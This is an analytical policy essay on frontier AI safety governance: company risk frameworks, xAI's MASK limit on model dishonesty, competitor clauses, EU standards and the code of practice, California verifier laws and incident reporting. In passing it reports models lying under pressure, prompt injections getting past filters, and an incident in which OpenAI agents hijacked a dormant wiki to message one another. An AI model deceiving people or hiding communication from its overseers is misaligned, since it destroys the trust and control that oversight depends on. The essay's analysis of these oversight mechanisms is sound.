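All six companies give some conditions for holding back a release, but METR found conditions for halting development only at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Meta wrote that it "will stop development" if a model reaches Meta's critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk, while OpenAI's rule for critical models lets development continue if the safeguards are good enough.

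OpenAI also changed how it assesses risk. Under its 2023 framework, it graded the risk that remained after safeguards and set a maximum grade for release. Under the 2025 version, it grades the model's capability and separately judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This makes it clearer what the testers measure, but leaves the final decision at least as open to interpretation as before.

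None of the six companies has given an outsider the final decision. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as High in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this classification required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that can also act alone over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler found the wording clear. No independent body could settle the question before OpenAI released the model.

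### xAI's limit on lying

xAI relied on numbers more than most of its peers, and one of them was unusually easy to check. It concerned MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by Ren and colleagues, introduced it with more than 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. A tester puts the model in a situation that rewards lying, then asks it about the same matter in a neutral setting. The answer counts as a lie if the model's neutral answers are consistent and its answer under pressure contradicts them. This separates lying from ignorance, because a model that consistently believes something false can repeat it without lying.

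In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft that applied only to models not yet in development and promised an update within three months. The update took six months. It is dated 20 August, and in it xAI (2025) required a model to have a "dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" before deployment. The company's model card for Grok 4, which was already on the market, has the same date and reports a rate of 43%, slightly below the limit.

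xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), published six days later, reports a rate of 71.9%. xAI did not mention the limit and wrote that the result did not "currently pose serious concerns", because the model was for coding and the company did not expect it to be widely used as a general assistant. But the same card explains that xAI ran the test because people can use the model for general chat. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the limit has no exception for a model's purpose or capability.

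xAI had a better argument available. Its framework allows that, for some types of release, the expected benefits may outweigh the risks shown by a particular benchmark. But xAI did not make that case in the card. It argued instead that the risk was low, partly because the model was less capable than Grok 4. This is a reason to think the release did little harm, but not to think it met the condition. And Gallagher argues that lying may matter more in a coding agent, which acts on a user's systems, than in a chatbot.

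| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate | Version of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | MASK |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | MASK |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | MASK |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% | Modified MASK |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified |
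| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified |

The figures come from xAI's cards, except those for Grok 4 Fast, which come from *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in Microsoft's model catalogue. If they are right, the version without reasoning also exceeded the limit.

Grok 4.1 passed narrowly, with a dishonesty rate of 49%. (Gallagher mistakenly calls this an honesty rate.) xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) credits honesty training with reducing how often the model lies, though both versions lied more often than Grok 4. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample of the situations that matter, the standard error of the 49% figure is √(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. The test therefore couldn't distinguish a model at 49% from one slightly over the limit. A company that wanted real assurance would require a result some distance below the limit.

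xAI's other number, the limit of 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, was also less definite than it looked. In tests of Grok 4.1's input filter, 3% of restricted biology questions got through, but 20% did when testers added a prompt injection, text that tries to override the model's instructions. For chemistry the figures were 0% and 12%. If these are the relevant tests, xAI met its limit without attacks and missed it with them. The framework doesn't specify which it meant.

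xAI kept both numbers in December 2025, again without an exception for coding models. SB 53 took effect two days after the date on that framework, so a promise xAI had already read loosely now had legal force. The next card in the table, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), reports 27% on "a modified version" of MASK without describing the modification. The card gives Grok 4's score as 43%, the same as before, so the comparison may involve two different tests. xAI also offered Grok 4.20 in a mode in which several agents work together, and gave no score for it because the test's instructions interfered with theirs. Outsiders can't tell whether that mode met the condition.

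The framework of 30 June 2026 dropped the limit and contains neither number. It refers instead to "a set of benchmarks" and an "overall judgment based on all the available evidence". xAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated six days later, describes the model's MASK result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

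The new score of 0.67% comes from a regraded test that doesn't count an answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. This correction is reasonable, because obvious role-play doesn't deceive anyone. But it makes the old limit meaningless on the new scale, and the cards don't show how much of the fall came from a more honest model and how much from the grading. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives 1.90%, nearly three times the rate for Grok 4.5, after a correction to the MASK result. Readers now have no limit to judge that increase against.

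The new framework is stronger in some ways. xAI now promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, and will "only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if its risks are acceptable, whereas the old limit covered only deployment. However, xAI decides what is acceptable, and outsiders can no longer detect a breach by comparing two numbers, as they did within days in August 2025.

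### Competitor clauses

A baseline such as Amazon's can let rivals move a threshold without any announcement, whereas a competitor clause lets a company openly relax its safeguards because of what a rival has done. OpenAI introduced such a clause in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". The conditions were that OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

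Google DeepMind's wording in February 2025 was broader, stating that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google DeepMind's clause can apply if others have not made similar promises, whereas OpenAI's requires a rival to release something dangerous. Anthropic wrote in its policy at the time that if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" while urging the US government to act.

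The main argument for these clauses is that one developer's restraint may change nothing. Someone who wants help with a weapon will use the least protected model that is good enough, so stronger filters on other models inconvenience legitimate users and stop few attackers. Restraint may also do harm if the careful company loses the customers and researchers that give it influence. After Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead", as Gallagher reports.

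A company with no legitimate way to relax a rule may also be tempted to misread its tests. Outsiders can more easily see and criticise an open change to the rule. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because the alternative was a ruinous slowdown, though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

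However, the clauses let the developer with the weakest safeguards set the level for everyone. Suppose five companies block 99% of dangerous requests and a sixth releases an equally capable model that blocks 90%. If the others fall to 91%, each is still "more protective" than the sixth, but they now let through nine times as many dangerous requests. The argument that restraint changes nothing also assumes that attackers know which model is weakest and can use it. Many probably try the model they already have. And if the sixth company later repairs its filters, the other five would need a reason to restore theirs.

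A company must also judge its rival's safeguards from outside, and it has a commercial interest in finding them poor. OpenAI's conditions partly address this by requiring a public announcement, which gives the rival a chance to object. They are better than Google DeepMind's wording, which has neither a definite trigger nor a minimum. A good clause would also make the adjustment expire unless the company renewed it with new evidence.

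Gallagher concludes that rules written by companies "will converge on the weakest rules". The frameworks only partly support this. They have become more alike by adding things such as risk areas, regular testing and named attackers. They have weakened mostly in their promises that could stop a release.

### Reading peer practice as evidence

Peer practice is most useful for showing the minimum that a vague promise requires. If every comparable developer tests its strongest models before release, a company that promised "appropriate" testing and did none will find that hard to justify. Nolan (2025) used this reasoning in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* when she called the missing system card an "industry-standard" report. xAI published one the following month. Courts may also treat an industry's custom as evidence of reasonable care.

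Common practice among companies is weak evidence of what is enough. When no company gives a number for how well its safeguards must work, the task may be too hard for now, or all of them may prefer not to be tied down. Checking whether any company has tried can often show which explanation is right. xAI showed that a developer could publish a limit on dishonesty and report results against it, so the lack of such limits elsewhere is partly a choice, though xAI's experience also shows that a first attempt can be crude.

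Counting how many frameworks include a practice can also mislead. If five companies fill in METR's template, their agreement reflects METR's judgement and the EU's more than five separate decisions. A practice counts for more when companies arrived at it independently and when following it had a downside for them, such as a delayed launch. Model cards are better evidence than frameworks because they show what a company did when a result was inconvenient.

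Copying between companies has become mutual permission to do less when they mention rivals mainly as a justification. Other signs are a threshold that rises with each competitor's release, an exception or new grading method that appears soon after a bad score, and escape clauses that spread from company to company while numerical limits do not. Some of these changes have innocent explanations, and the regrading of MASK may have one. It helps to list what a company adopted from its peers in a revision and what it dropped. In June 2026, xAI adopted the EU code's risk areas and a yearly assessment, as well as an overall judgement much like OpenAI's, and dropped its only two numerical limits.

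## Technical standards and independent verifiers

xAI could drop its limit on dishonesty because xAI had written it. No company can edit a technical standard on its own, and some laws reward companies that follow one, so standards bodies look well placed to define words such as "adequate". But the main AI standards in use by the end of 2026 mostly describe how a company should organise its work, and leave open how much risk is too much.

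### How a committee's draft acquires legal force

Since 1985 the European Union has tended to write only "essential requirements" into its product laws and leave the technical detail to standards bodies, according to a European Commission reply to the European Ombudsman. For AI, those bodies are CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee, JTC 21. Experts apply to join through their national body, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers, who advise on the law but do not draft or vote.

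EN 18286, on quality management, was the first of the committee's standards for the AI Act to be published. The Commission requested AI standards on 22 May 2023 (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*) and amended the request in 2025. The committee's draft went to members in October 2025 for the enquiry stage, when outsiders can also comment (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026 (CEN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026), and CEN-CENELEC announced publication at the end of July (*EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The standard took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026). It took three years and almost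 five months to get from the request to legal effect, and quality management is only one of the ten areas the request covers.

A blog post by Adam Leon Smith attributes the delay to the complexity of the task, the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee, and parts of the Act that existing international work did not cover. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (October 2025) describes a temporary shortcut that lets a draft skip the formal vote if it does well at the enquiry stage. Comments from the enquiry are then deferred to the next edition, so a serious gap found at that stage may be fixed only after the first edition has taken legal effect. EN 18286 went to a formal vote despite this option.

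Late technical standards can delay a legal duty as well as its interpretation. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, asked for 24 more months before the deadline in *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, then postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. The recitals, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), name late standards as one reason why complying had become a heavier burden than expected.

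The reference in the Official Journal creates a presumption of conformity. If a provider follows the standard, the authorities must treat it as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise. In the Eleventh Circuit's hypothetical, where two equally qualified experts disagree about a security measure, a provider with this presumption would win. But EN 18286 covers only the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires, so a company can follow it fully and still break the Act's rules on accuracy or human oversight. An annex to each cited standard matches its clauses to articles of the Act.

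Laws can also refer to standards without presuming that a developer who follows them complies with the law. SB 53 does this, and a developer could satisfy that part of the law by describing very little. A contract can be stricter. If a hospital buys an AI system on condition that the supplier keeps a certain certificate, the hospital can sue when the certificate lapses, without involving a regulator.

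Harmonised standards, which can shift the burden of proof in this way, are written at the Commission's request and cited in the Official Journal. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that they form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, argued from these rulings that the public should also learn who drafts the AI standards and see the minutes of meetings. The Commission replied that the rulings do not cover drafts, because drafts have no legal effect. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration but suggested ways to make the standards bodies more open. Under the Commission's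 interpretation, people can now request the text of EN 18286 from it, but not the papers that would show who argued for which clause.

### Thresholds, tests and management processes

A standard is most helpful for interpreting "adequately mitigated" if it sets a threshold, and next most helpful if it specifies a test that two laboratories could repeat. Most existing documents require a process for deciding what is adequate, which helps least.

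| Document | Threshold for dangerous capability | Test method | Management process |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | No | No | Yes |
| EN 18286 (2026) | No | No | Yes |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | No | No | Yes |
| NIST's draft on misuse risk (2025) | Left to the developer | General advice | Yes |
| CAISI's evaluations of particular models | No | Its own tests, which bind nobody | No |

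ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews by which an organisation runs its AI work. An outside body can certify that the organisation has such a system and uses it. But the organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the standard doesn't include a method for testing, for example, whether a model helps people make weapons. Two certified developers could therefore reach opposite decisions about releasing the same model.

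The Commission ruled out ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 of the AI Act because it found that the two management systems differ fundamentally in purpose and in what they mean by "risk". ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation can assess against its own objectives, whereas the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm.

EN 18286 fits the Act better but still covers management: governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. In its checklist for harmonised standards, the Commission favours reproducible tests, and requirements on a product's properties rather than on a company's competence or resources. A quality management standard can hardly meet that preference, since the Act itself requires the management system. More specific content would have to come from the other areas in the request, which include accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.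 When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems.

None of this work targets frontier models as such. The Commission's request covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, whereas the duties of frontier developers come from the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. The European Union's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* extends the presumption of conformity to those models too, but only if there is a standard to follow. *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission wanted to try the EU's code of practice first, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030.

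In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary guidance. Its AI Risk Management Framework organises risk management under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. Its January 2025 draft on the misuse of powerful models gives more relevant advice, on predicting and measuring misuse before release, but the developer still decides what level of risk is acceptable. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests particular models. Its evaluations are useful examples of competent testing, but companies don't have to reach any given score.

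### Verifiers who bring their own tests

Under a system of licensed verifiers, a government approves organisations that propose their own tests, so it does not have to wait for a committee of experts to agree on them.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws of this kind on 9 September 2026. SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". An applicant must show its qualifications and list the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical expertise, can assess a model's risks and is independent of the companies it assesses. The agency must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

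These criteria settle who is fit to judge a model and leave open what a safe model is. The bill was more ambitious in June. It would have created a seven-member commission to write two tiers of standards, one for meeting California's legal requirements and one for substantially exceeding them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Even then, the upper tier would have turned on whether a system's risk was "appropriate" to its purpose and possible harms, so the commission would have had another open word to define. Legislators dropped both the commission and the tiers. (GovBuddy's summary, printed above the final text, still describes the commission.)

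Verifiers will therefore propose their own metrics, and a developer will be able to choose among verifiers. As one check on this, each verifier must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report summarising its standards and methods. Someone comparing these reports could notice if one verifier used much easier tests than the others.

The second law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards", but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". An auditor's report must state any deficiencies, whether the company followed its own safety protocols,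 and what the auditor could not assess. The report goes to the company, which does not have to publish it.

SB 813 states that no developer has to hire a verifier, and AB 1405 regulates auditors but does not require anyone to be audited. As of July 2026, California had not required independent AI audits, though legislators had repeatedly tried to. Committee staff thought the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and by what standards, which these laws begin to provide. MLex (2026) called them "just the first step" towards audit duties. In November the state proposed making verification mandatory (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

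Illinois's SB 315, which the governor had signalled he would sign, requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, publish a summary of the findings and give state authorities access to the report. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few exist yet for AI. Four business groups, in a letter that the Assembly committee quotes, called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". The first auditors in Illinois would largely have to develop these practices themselves.

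Under the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, CAISI would license verifiers. Large frontier developers would have to hire one twice a year to check their compliance and assess the "adequacy" of their frameworks. The verifiers, private firms under federal supervision, would therefore decide what "adequate" means.

### Who pays, and what an audit is worth in court

Under SB 813, the assessed company may pay the verifier reasonable market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. AB 1405 forbids auditors to assess their own work or to assign anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the past 12 months. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law applies that ban only during the audit, so an auditor could join the company immediately after issuing a favourable report.

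The register may be expensive. The state estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The agency can charge registration fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 20 auditors registered and their fees covered the whole estimated cost, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year, which would exclude most small nonprofits and university groups. The legislature could avoid this by paying part of the cost.

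According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, an early version of SB 813 could have protected developers in lawsuits if a verifier had certified their models. Under the final law, an audit that follows a standard identified under the statute is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. A developer can offer the audit as evidence of care, and the injured person can argue that it tested the wrong thing. Failing to follow such a standard does not by itself create liability.

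An audit in California gives a developer much less legal protection than conformity with a cited standard does in Europe, where the authorities have to disprove compliance. This difference seems right as long as verifiers choose their own metrics, because stronger protection would reward developers for finding the least demanding verifier.

### Four objections

The business group Bitkom complained that Europe's standards committees were too slow, while the California Chamber of Commerce argued that seven commissioners could not replace the thousands of experts whom standards bodies bring together over many years. Both points are fair, because wide agreement takes time. The European Commission could write its own "common specifications" if a standard proves deficient, but it told the Ombudsman it had no plans to do so. For frontier AI, a standard on how to report tests would stay useful longer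 than a list of tests, because it could require a developer to disclose how many people attacked a model, for how long and with what access, whatever the model was.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained that large technology companies dominate JTC 21. The Commission pointed to a survey from March 2025, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It also argued that the work needs industry's knowledge and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. The survey weakens the claim that companies hold a simple majority, but it does not establish who has influence. It does not measure who has time to draft, and some "independents" may be consultants with corporate clients. Outsiders cannot check this because the committee does not disclose affiliations.

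Consumer and small-business groups also take part in writing the standards. The consumer body ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and a small-business association leads the working group on quality and risk management. The EU gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year and the trade unions' confederation €366,000 for work on standards of every kind, not only AI.

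Critics complain that standards prescribe process instead of outcomes, and this is true of the documents in the table. Process still has some value, since a management standard could require the internal audits that most frameworks in the SaferAI study left out. But a developer could not use such a standard to determine when a model is too dangerous to release.

Dependence on clients is the hardest problem to fix. If a verifier has four clients that pay equally and one leaves after a harsh report, it loses a quarter of its income, even though no contract tied its fee to the result. Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators, and wants them to publish their reviews, including any disagreement with the developer's risk assessment. The federal draft relies on licensing, since CAISI would receive the results and could revoke a licence. Publication looks like the best of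 these protections, because a verifier that approved a dangerous model would have published its reasoning under its own name, where others could check it. California's two laws do not require verifiers to publish their reviews.

### Checking a claim of conformity

1. Which document does the company claim to follow, and which edition? Nobody can check a claim to follow "international standards".
2. Has a law given that document effect, and for which duty? In BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), dated 23 July, the British standards body wrote that EN 18286 provided a presumption of conformity. The Official Journal carried no reference to it for almost another twelve weeks, so until then the presumption did not exist. The Journal gives the date, and the annex to the standard lists the articles it covers.
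3. What did the checker examine? A certificate for a management system can stay valid while the company releases several new models, none of which the certifier has tested.
4. Who set the pass mark? If the company did, the certificate means little without it, so ask for the criteria as well.
5. Who did the checking, and who chose and paid them? A company's own declaration needs more supporting evidence than an outsider's report. For an outside verifier, find out whether it has ever published an unfavourable finding about a client.
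6. What could the checker not see? AB 1405 will require auditors to list gaps in their evidence and access. A company that shows only the signed statement at the end has withheld the part that limits it.
7. What happens if the claim is wrong? A customer may be able to sue for breach of contract, and a European authority can set out to disprove conformity. In California, the state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General, but AB 1405 sets no penalty for the company that relied on the audit.

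## Regulators' guidance and codes of practice

The European Commission has had to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of frontier models since August 2026, but the EU has no technical standard for these models. The Commission therefore needed working definitions of "systemic risk" and "serious incident" long before the standards committees could supply any. It wrote guidelines on who has to comply and appointed outside experts to draft a code of practice on how to comply. Both documents came out in July 2025, and neither changed the law.

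### Which models pose a "systemic risk"

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has "a significant impact on the Union market", through a model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. That definition is open to dispute, but legislators made it usable with the presumption that applies above 10^25 computing operations. The Commission explained how to count those operations in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

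Developers count all the computation that contributed to a model's abilities. This includes generating synthetic training data that they keep private, even the samples they discard. They leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any larger model whose abilities they distil into a smaller one. A distilled model can therefore have dangerous abilities and stay under the threshold, but the Commission can designate such a model individually. Estimates may be off by up to 30%. A developer should make its estimate before the main training run starts, and has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows the model will cross the threshold.

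A developer can contest the classification, but it has to supply the evidence, and its safeguards don't count as evidence. The Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, which the developer must do anyway.

The Commission uses a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Its working paper had proposed 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission raised the figure because its examples of models below 10^23 came from academic groups and nonprofits that had trained them only for research. The threshold is only indicative, so a model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose even if its developer used 10^24 operations to train it. The public consultation opened on 22 April 2025 and the final guidelines appeared on 18 July, less than three months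 later, whereas the first European AI standard took more than three years.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Suppose the original took 6 × 10^25 operations. A company that fine-tunes it with 5 × 10^24 is far below the limit of 2 × 10^25. But if the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit becomes a third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24, and the company counts as a provider, with all the duties that follow. Companies that build on large models therefore have reason to ask how much computation went into them.

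The guidelines also partly settle what it means to deploy a model. The Commission considers a model that a company uses only internally to have been placed on the EU market if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. Fuller's approach would lead to a similar reading.

### What the code settles and what it leaves open

Independent experts chaired the nine-month drafting of the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The code lists four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, a company must define measurable tiers of model capability,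 including at least one its model hasn't reached. It may develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the risks "acceptable" after allowing for a safety margin.

The company decides where the risk tiers lie, how large the safety margin is and what "acceptable" means. It must justify these choices in a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Commission and the code's drafters have settled which models are covered, which dangers count and what a company has to write down, but not how much risk is too much.

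The glossary has the same limit, because it defines "appropriate" partly by what other providers do. Something is "appropriate" if it is suitable and necessary for managing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. "Best practice" is what providers of these models accept as working best, and the "state of the art" is research and technology that goes beyond it. This is better than having no definition, because a company that falls behind its peers now has to explain why. But comparing providers won't reveal anything they all neglect.

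The drafters were much more exact about security against outside attackers. Signatories must protect their models against a team roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. A security team can design a test around that description. However, a model is exempt if it is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little, but the threshold, like the Amazon baseline, moves with rivals' releases, so each stronger open model exempts more closed ones.

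### Incident reporting, from the statute to a date

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, explains. The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, meaning finished products, and not for the models inside them. The European Commission's guidelines apply the list of harms in that definition to models and add serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. The code of practice, published eight days before the guidelines, sets a reporting deadline for each kind of harm.

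| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Three of these deadlines match the ones that legislators had set for high-risk AI systems elsewhere in the Act, so the drafters' main addition was the five days for cybersecurity. A company gets longer to report a death than a power cut, probably because authorities can still limit the damage from failing infrastructure if they hear about it quickly.

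The deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved, or finds a reasonable likelihood that it was. Suppose attackers use a model to break into a hospital's network on 1 March, and the developer finds out on 20 March. Its first report is due by 25 March. The report must cover the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its role, what the company is doing, and what it recommends the authorities do. An analysis of the root cause can follow. If the incident is still unresolved, the next report is due within four weeks, by 22 April. If the company resolves it on 30 April, the final report is due by 29 June. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

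On 4 November 2025 the European Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). Legislators had written only that developers must report "without undue delay", but developers can now find out what to send, to whom and by when.

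The meaning of "serious" is still unsettled, and the law firm Latham & Watkins noted that the code leaves the criteria for reporting unclear. Near misses have no separate deadline, but they can require a company to revisit its risk assessment.

The code sets reporting deadlines in days, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported a 2026 incident on time. OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, in roughly 18,000 posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The Commission later acknowledged receiving a report but wouldn't say when OpenAI had sent it. OpenAI had five days from learning of its agents' role if the takeover was a serious cybersecurity breach, or fifteen if it was serious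 harm to property. But nobody had stolen anything or shown measurable harm, so it may have been neither, in which case the code sets no deadline.

### What changed between drafts, and who wanted it

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had sixteen commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final version has ten. This doesn't prove that the code became weaker, because drafters can merge commitments without losing anything.

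The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* leaves out key performance indicators, which are preset measures of whether a company is doing what it promised. The drafters told readers not to expect them in the final code either, and made the reporting commitments more exact instead. A company now has to send the AI Office more information, but the code contains fewer fixed measures to judge it by. In the introduction, the drafters attributed their revisions to stakeholder feedback in general.

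The evidence of who wanted what is clearer for outside evaluation. Companies argued that requiring independent evaluators went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the working groups, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework", according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws. The code gave each side part of what it wanted. Signatories must use outside evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or they can't find anyone suitable. They must also give independent researchers free access to their most capable models after release. They may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and they can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

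The main objection to codes of practice is that the companies that have to follow one also help to write it, and can refuse to sign if they dislike the result. The drafters needed the companies' expertise, since few people outside the leading developers know how to test such models. But they also needed the companies' signatures, which gives companies influence even when their arguments are weak. The exception for companies that can't find an evaluator is a likely example of this influence. It is reasonable while there are few evaluators, but a company that makes little effort to find one could rely on it for years.

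### Who signed, and what signing is worth

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In 2025 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. PPC Land reported in July 2025 that Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

Signing the code gives a company less protection than following a European technical standard would, because the authorities don't have to presume that a signatory complies with the Act. But the European Commission promises to focus on whether signatories follow the code, and it may reduce their fines. Companies that don't sign are likely to receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission also expects them to compare their own measures with the code and explain how they comply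 with the Act. Meta, which refused to sign, therefore can't ignore the code, although it can defend a different method. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may influence expectations elsewhere.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The duties on developers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year later. Hart described a similar arrangement, in which sanctions apply only after experts have specified what a general duty requires. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms that the 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for most and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The amendments did not postpone enforcement against developers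 of general-purpose models. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions with developers and to use its formal powers when those discussions aren't enough.

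The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission wanted to know how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies also had to answer questions about copyright. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can make a further request and then fine it if it still doesn't answer.

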